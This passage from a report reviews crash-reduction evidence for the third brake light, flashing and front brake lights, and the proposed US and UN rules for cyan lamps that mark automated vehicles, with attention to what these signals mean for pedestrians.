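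Their final estimates also allow for older cars whose owners had added the lamp:

| Years | Lower 95% confidence limit | Estimated reduction in rear impacts | Upper 95% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| 1987 | 6.1% | 8.5% | 10.9% |
| 1988 | 4.8% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| 1989–1995 | 2.9% | 4.3% | 5.8% |

Other studies found similar effects. Farmer (1996), in *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps*, used insurance claims from 1986 to 1991 and found 5% fewer rear-end collisions. Bar-Gera and Schechtman (2005), in *The Effect of Center High Mounted Stop Lamp (CHMSL) on Rear-End Accidents*, report an estimate for Israel close to the later American ones.

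A 4.3% reduction was still well worth the cost of about $13.60 per vehicle in 1994 dollars. Kahane and Hertz calculated that once every car and light truck had the lamp, it would prevent $655 million of property damage a year for about $206 million. They found little or no effect on fatal crashes, in which the car in front was less often braking and the vehicle behind was more often travelling fast.

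### Why the effect shrank

The usual explanation is that drivers notice an unfamiliar lamp, then pay less attention to it as it becomes common. This fits the decline from 1987 to 1989, which Kahane and Hertz measured with the same method throughout. It also fits the large effects in the trials, when very few other cars had the lamp.

The 1986 result is hard to explain by novelty. The lamp was newer to most drivers then than in 1987, yet its measured effect was significantly smaller. If that was because drivers needed time to learn what the lamp meant, the trials should have found small effects too.

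Novelty also can't explain the whole benefit. The effect showed no significant decline between 1989 and 1995, even as the lamp spread to most cars on the road, though a very slow decline remains possible. Light trucks began to get the lamp in the 1991 model year, when drivers already knew it from cars. Kahane and Hertz found 5% fewer rear impacts for trucks with the lamp, though the confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 9.4%.

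Some of the apparent fall was statistical. Kahane's estimate of 11.3% for 1987 was too high because he assumed that vehicle age had the same effect every year, when its effect is weaker in nearly new cars. A better correction for age gives 8.5%.

Lamps added to older cars make the comparison group safer, which could also hide part of the benefit. Kahane and Hertz assumed that 10% of the older cars had an added lamp. For a constant effect of 8.5% to look like 4.3% after 1988, about 56% of them would need to have had one, which is implausible.

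The gap between the lamp's effectiveness in the trials and on the road is harder to explain because the data differ. Drivers reported their own crashes in the trials, while the road estimates use police reports. Kahane and Hertz doubt that this difference could explain the whole decline, particularly since the lamp worked about equally well in injury crashes and property-damage-only crashes.

Chance probably contributed to the large reduction measured in the trials. NHTSA's study of summer 1986 included 1,571 rear impacts to cars with the lamp, about 15 times as many as the trials, so the trials had only about 100. With so few impacts, a measured reduction of 35% is compatible with a true reduction of roughly 16% to 50%. Even 16% is well above the lasting effect.

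*The High Mounted Brake Lamp* (1999) blames the original research for the light's smaller-than-expected effect, arguing that it lacked evidence for the high position and a valid theory of how drivers behave. The paper compares an expected 50% reduction in crashes with an actual reduction of 4%, but the 50% covers only crashes in which the car in front was braking. The lasting reduction in those crashes is about 6.5%, so the trials overstated the effect roughly eightfold, rather than the twelvefold implied by the paper's comparison.

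### Where the lamp still helps

The lasting effect varied with the setting. These averages come from five states between 1989 and 1995:

| Setting | Reduction in rear impacts |
|---|---|
| Away from traffic signals and signs | 6.1% |
| At traffic signals and signs | 1.8% |
| Daylight | 4.7% |
| Dark, dawn or dusk | 2.3% |
| Two vehicles in the crash | 5.5% |
| Three or more vehicles | 2.5% |

Kahane and Hertz conclude that the lamp works best in simple scenes, where less competes for the driver's attention. That is plausible, but a driver approaching a red light already expects the car ahead to stop, so the lamp adds less information there even if the driver sees it.

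According to TR News, the reduction in the two NHTSA trials was greatest from dusk to dawn, the opposite of the later pattern. A single high lamp may have stood out in the dark when few cars had one, and become less noticeable once every car did.

In 1987 the lamp prevented a larger share of crashes involving three or more vehicles than of two-vehicle crashes, but this pattern also reversed later. Drivers may have begun to ignore lamps two cars ahead, but Kahane and Hertz also point to the growing number of tall vans and tinted windows, which block the view. If drivers could no longer see the lamp through the car in between, it no longer gave them the extra information it once had.

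A display could restore that information. In *Optimizing Followers' Car-Following Behaviors using Rear-Facing eHMIs*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a large SUV to show drivers behind it what the car ahead of the SUV was doing. Their four designs ranged from an icon that turned red when that car braked to live video. The 30 drivers generally braked sooner when the cars ahead braked one after another, and they showed no signs of overload. The experiment can't show whether drivers would still respond as quickly after years of seeing such screens.

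### Making the lamp flash

Flashing could make a brake lamp more noticeable or show how hard a car is braking. *Rear-End Collisions Reduced* (1974) reports a trial of an amber light on San Francisco taxis that signalled deceleration. Taxis with the light had 60.6% fewer rear-end collisions per mile than the control group. But the trial couldn't show how much of the reduction came from the deceleration signal and how much came from having an extra light in the middle of the car.

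NHTSA later ran a test in the same city on taxis whose centre lamps flashed to show deceleration. According to TR News, the added information did not reduce crashes further. The earlier benefit may therefore have come mostly from the extra light.

US rules require brake lamps to burn steadily, but drivers can buy devices that make them pulse. A Federal Register notice (2026) describes a company's request for an exemption to run trucks whose rear lamps pulse four times in two seconds when the driver brakes.

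NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in August, describes a planned study of such lamps with up to 270 drivers but contains no results. On a test track, 30 people will follow cars with steady or flashing lamps while researchers examine how well they judge distance and time to collision. The researchers will also use eye tracking to check whether flashing lamps in other lanes draw their gaze. Another 40 will drive a simulator in three sessions, partly to test whether their response changes with repeated exposure. The other 200 will watch videos and explain what they think the lamps mean.

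The lamps in this study flash whenever the driver presses the brake. Under United Nations rules, an "emergency stop signal" comes on only during hard braking, so it shows following drivers that the vehicle is braking hard, which a steady lamp does not. A lamp that flashes every time the driver brakes gives the same information as a steady one, and it may attract less attention as more vehicles use it.

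### A brake light on the front

A brake light on the front of a car would also show pedestrians that the car is braking. *Front Brake Lights Could Significantly Reduce the Number of Road Accidents* (Jarke, 2025) reports that the idea dates back to patents from the 1920s, but that no manufacturer had adopted it as of June 2025. It also reports that researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria reconstructed accidents at junctions and estimated that the lamp could have prevented up to 17% of them. This estimate is a prediction about how drivers would respond, and such predictions were far off for the third brake light.

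Eisele and Petzoldt tested the lamp with online videos in *Effects of a frontal brake light on pedestrians' willingness to cross* (2023). They explained the lamp to 29 people and showed them cars that had it. Another 19 people saw the same cars without it. Participants rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 10. When a car approaching at 30 km/h braked over its last 32 metres, the average rating at five metres was 6.8 with the lamp and 5.2 without.

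When the car did not brake, people were less willing to cross if it had an unlit lamp than if it had no lamp. At 30 metres and 30 km/h, their average ratings were 5.6 with the lamp and 6.6 without it. People seem to have taken the unlit lamp as a warning, but the evidence is weak. The overall difference was only just significant (p = 0.045), and the reported F(1, 94) implies 96 independent participants, but there were only 48. The analysis apparently treated each person's two ratings of a video as if they came from different people.

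Eisele and Petzoldt describe a trial in which 102 vehicles at an airport had front brake lights for three and a half months. Staff said the lights improved communication and safety, but real-world use has so far produced no evidence about collisions.

### What carries over to automated vehicles

The third brake light had advantages that most displays for pedestrians lack. Braking switches it on, so the car's software doesn't have to detect anyone or predict what they will do. It means only that the car is braking, which is true for everyone who sees it. Drivers had little to learn, because a red light on the back of a car already had that meaning, and almost every new American car got the lamp in the same model year. By contrast, de Winter and Dodou point out that the international standards document on displays for automated vehicles doesn't specifically recommend how they should look.

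A front brake light would share most of these advantages, but pedestrians would use it for a different decision. A following driver who sees a brake light slows down, which is usually safe even if the car ahead barely brakes, whereas a pedestrian who sees one may step into the road. The experiments on braking messages found that people can take "I am braking" to mean "I will let you cross", so even an accurate light can mislead them.

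The third brake light's benefit was smaller on the road than in the fleet trials, and the same could happen with displays for pedestrians. Most experiments with pedestrians last an hour or two and use displays that participants have never seen before, just as the light was new to drivers in the fleet trials. Their results could greatly overstate the lasting benefit, although the size of the overstatement can't be estimated from the light's history.

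Crash records would take a long time to show whether external signals on automated vehicles reduce pedestrian crashes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.3% reduction, researchers would need roughly 8,000 crashes in each of two equally exposed fleets, one with the signal and one without. American cars had enough rear-end collisions to reach that number within months, but automated vehicles would reach it only after hitting thousands of pedestrians.

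## Blue-green lamps that mark a car as driving itself

On 23 October 2026, NHTSA proposed rules for a cyan (blue-green) lamp that would show only whether a car is driving itself. This makes the lamp an identity cue, unlike a brake light, which shows what a car is doing. Passenger cars in the United States have had red brake lights, amber turn signals and white headlamps for decades (Claims Journal, *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car*, 2026), so cyan would be new to most people.

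The proposal would change Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108, the national rule for vehicle lighting. Manufacturers could fit the lamps but would not have to. Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, gives the conditions for those that do:

- The vehicle has four to eight lamps in total. The front, the rear and each side must have at least one lamp and no more than two.
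- Each lamp is at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground and visually separate from other lights.
- The lamps burn steadily, and all of them switch on and off together.
- They light up only when the automated system is driving and nobody has to watch the road.
- The vehicle has no other cyan lamps along its body.

Automated trucks could use them too, according to Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*.

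The public had until 25 November to comment. NHTSA often needs several months or more to finalise a proposal like this. The agency's main argument is that without a standard, manufacturers might choose different lights, which could confuse or distract other drivers.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that NHTSA has not quantified any safety benefit from the lamps and considers its information too limited to require them on every automated vehicle. The third brake light became mandatory only after fleet trials measured its effect on crashes. An optional lamp needs less justification, and NHTSA expects it to add no regulatory costs.

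### Police, rescuers and people at the wheel

Dow (2026), in *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for robotaxis, following Mercedes/China*, gives two practical reasons for the lamp. A police officer may need to know that nobody is in the driver's seat. A rescuer who finds the seat empty needs to know there may be no driver to look for.

The second use depends on whether the lamp stays lit after a crash. Under the US draft, it is lit only while the automated system is driving, so it could be dark when the rescuer arrives if the crash shuts that system down. The UN group working on similar rules has not settled this either. In July 2026 it asked member countries which situations the lamp should cover, including parking (UNECE, *AV signalling*, 2026).

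The lamp would add the most information when someone is sitting in the driver's seat. An empty seat is already a strong clue that a car is driving itself, at least from close by and in good light. But a person reading a phone at the wheel could be breaking the law or letting the car drive, as some systems allow, and neither a police officer nor a pedestrian can tell which from outside. A pedestrian trying to make eye contact might also wait for a response from someone who isn't driving.

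Mercedes-Benz sold Drive Pilot, a system that let drivers stop supervising the car under certain conditions. Potter reports that the company tested turquoise lights on cars with Drive Pilot in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025. Mercedes has since abandoned the idea in favour of a "Level 2++" system, according to *Feds Want Robotaxis to Signal 'I'm driving' with Cyan-colored Lights*, an article from The Verge reposted by lamplighter (2026). Drivers remain responsible for the car at Level 2, so under the US draft the lamps would have to stay off.

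Dow and Potter both trace the proposal to Mercedes, but the technical details draw on guidance from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE first issued this guidance, a voluntary recommended practice, in May 2019, before the American tests. The latest revision is *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025).

The lamps could also mislead pedestrians for a second or two when a person takes over. Under the US draft, they would switch off as soon as someone has to watch the road again, but that person may still be looking up from a phone. Pedestrians could then think an attentive human is driving when nobody is fully attentive.

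### What an unlit car means

An optional lamp has another weakness. A lit lamp shows that a car is driving itself, but an unlit car could have a human driver or could be an automated car whose manufacturer chose not to fit the lamps. How much this matters depends on how many automated cars there are. If *a* is the share of passing cars that are driving themselves and *f* is the share of those with lamps, then the share of unlit cars that are driving themselves is

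*a*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *af*)

Some invented figures show how this changes:

| Cars driving themselves | Of those, cars with lamps | Unlit cars that are driving themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 82% |

While automated cars are rare, people who assume that an unlit car has a human driver will usually be right, even if half the automated cars have no lamps. If automated cars become common and many still lack lamps, that assumption will often be wrong. The draft would standardise the lamps' appearance, which avoids a confusing mix of colours, but it would leave the problem of automated cars without lamps to the manufacturers.

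### The United Nations draft

Potter reports that China is studying similar ways to identify automated cars. International work is further along at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose forum on vehicle rules includes many countries outside Europe.

In October 2025, an expert from GTB, an international group of vehicle-lighting specialists, presented the outline of a new UN regulation on marker lamps to the forum's working party on lighting. According to the session report excerpted in UNECE's *SAE J3134 Automated Driving System (ADS) marker lamp* (2025), the chair, France, Japan and the European parts suppliers' association supported lamps visible from every direction, so that the police and all road users, including pedestrians, could see them.

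Agreement on the details has been slower. UNECE's *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026), a report on a meeting in March, lists unresolved questions, including some about brightness, roof-mounted lamps and farm vehicles. Japan also asked whether the lamps comply with the Vienna Convention, a 1968 treaty on road traffic.

By September the group had a working draft of the regulation. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026) sets separate brightness levels for day and night and covers how to fit the lamps, which are optional for manufacturers. It also includes a tentative statement that countries may still prohibit their use. If that stays in, a car could have approved lamps that it isn't allowed to use in some countries.

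A second paper from the same month, UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), argues that the lamps would improve social acceptance, help with traffic enforcement and let emergency vehicles through more smoothly. The UN ideas differ from the US draft in several ways:

| | US draft | UN papers, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the lamps are lit | The system is driving and nobody has to watch the road | The system is driving (GTB's draft) |
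| Side lamps | One or two on each side | Optional (second paper) |
| Brightness | Steady | Steady, but dimmer at night (second paper) |
| Turn signals | Lamps stay visually separate from other lights | Lamps can be combined with turn signals (second paper) |
| Switching | All lamps together | A combined lamp goes dark on the side where the turn signal is on (second paper) |

The first difference could affect test cars. If an employee has to watch the road while the automated system drives, the US lamps would stay off, but GTB's wording suggests the UN lamps would be on. That could matter to police officers, who would find a responsible person in a supervised car but perhaps nobody in an unsupervised one.

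The rule on turn signals bears more directly on pedestrians and cyclists. A turn signal shows where the car is about to go, and a bright cyan lamp right beside it could make its flashing harder to see. Turning off the cyan lamp on that side avoids this problem when the turn signal is the more useful of the two. The US draft addresses the same risk by keeping the lamps apart. A combined lamp built to the UN paper would break both the US rule on separation and the rule that all lamps switch together, so a manufacturer would need separate lamps to use one design in both markets.

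The July questions to member countries also covered which existing lights a marker lamp could replace. Replacing a light instead of adding one would give people fewer lights to look at, but the new lamp would have to do the old one's job equally well.

GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the working party decided at one meeting to continue technical discussions on marker lamps and put off decisions on illuminated manufacturers' logos, supplementary signalling devices and turn signals projected onto the road. It also reports that representatives of vulnerable road users raised concerns. A marker lamp that is easy to pick out on today's cars may be much harder to pick out beside a glowing logo and a projected arrow.

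### What a pedestrian could learn from the lamp

Someone waiting to cross wants to know whether the car will stop, and a steady lamp gives them only indirect evidence. Suppose automated cars stop for 95% of waiting pedestrians and human drivers stop for 60%. A pedestrian who knew this would learn a lot from a cyan lamp, because seeing it would raise their estimate of the chance that the car will stop to 95%. But the lamp would look the same in the 5% of cases where an automated car drives on, whereas a correct intent signal would be dark.

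If pedestrians came to read a cyan lamp as "this car will stop", the lamp would mislead them whenever a marked car kept going, even if the lamp was working properly. A marker lamp should mislead fewer people at first than the faulty display at Leeds did, because the researchers there had told participants that a lit display meant the car was yielding. But pedestrians could start to read the lamp that way if they found that marked cars nearly always stopped.

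That experience could also tempt people to exploit marked cars by stepping out and relying on the software to brake. Experiments so far suggest more caution instead. "Self-driving" signs on a car made more people careful or uneasy than confident that it would stop, and viewers in British Columbia were slightly warier of supposedly self-driving cars. But these people had little or no experience of automated cars, so neither experiment can show how people would behave after crossing in front of marked cars every day for a year.

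The closest evidence on the lamp suggests that pedestrians would welcome it but mostly cross as they did before. Most participants in the work by Faas and colleagues wanted to know whether a car was driving itself. On average, however, neither a lamp in a later experiment nor the text label in the five-exterior experiment changed when people crossed. NHTSA's stated aim is to help people recognise automated cars, so a lamp could achieve that aim without improving crossing decisions.

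### One colour, two meanings

Many of the experiments on intent signals used cyan, the colour that regulators now want for lamps that mark a car as driving itself. The icons in the five-exterior experiment pulsed in cyan, as did the light band that Lee and colleagues tested at Leeds. Wilbrink and Oehl used a single cyan band that glowed steadily to show that the car was driving itself and pulsed to show that it was yielding.

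The US draft would rule out that design because it requires the lamps to burn steadily and allows no extra cyan lamps. The second UN paper also rejects flashing and any change in brightness except dimming at night. A manufacturer that wanted to show what a car is about to do would need another colour or another kind of device, such as the displays already on the roofs of Waymo's driverless taxis.

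The restriction makes sense because if some cars pulsed in cyan when yielding and others only glowed, a pedestrian who had learned the first system could misread the second. A steady lamp is also easier to police and explain. But the restriction rules out pulsing, the part of the signal that helped people in the Hi-Drive experiment. Under the US draft, a car would need two separate signals to show that it is driving itself and that it is yielding, and the pedestrian would have to find the one that matters while the car is still approaching.
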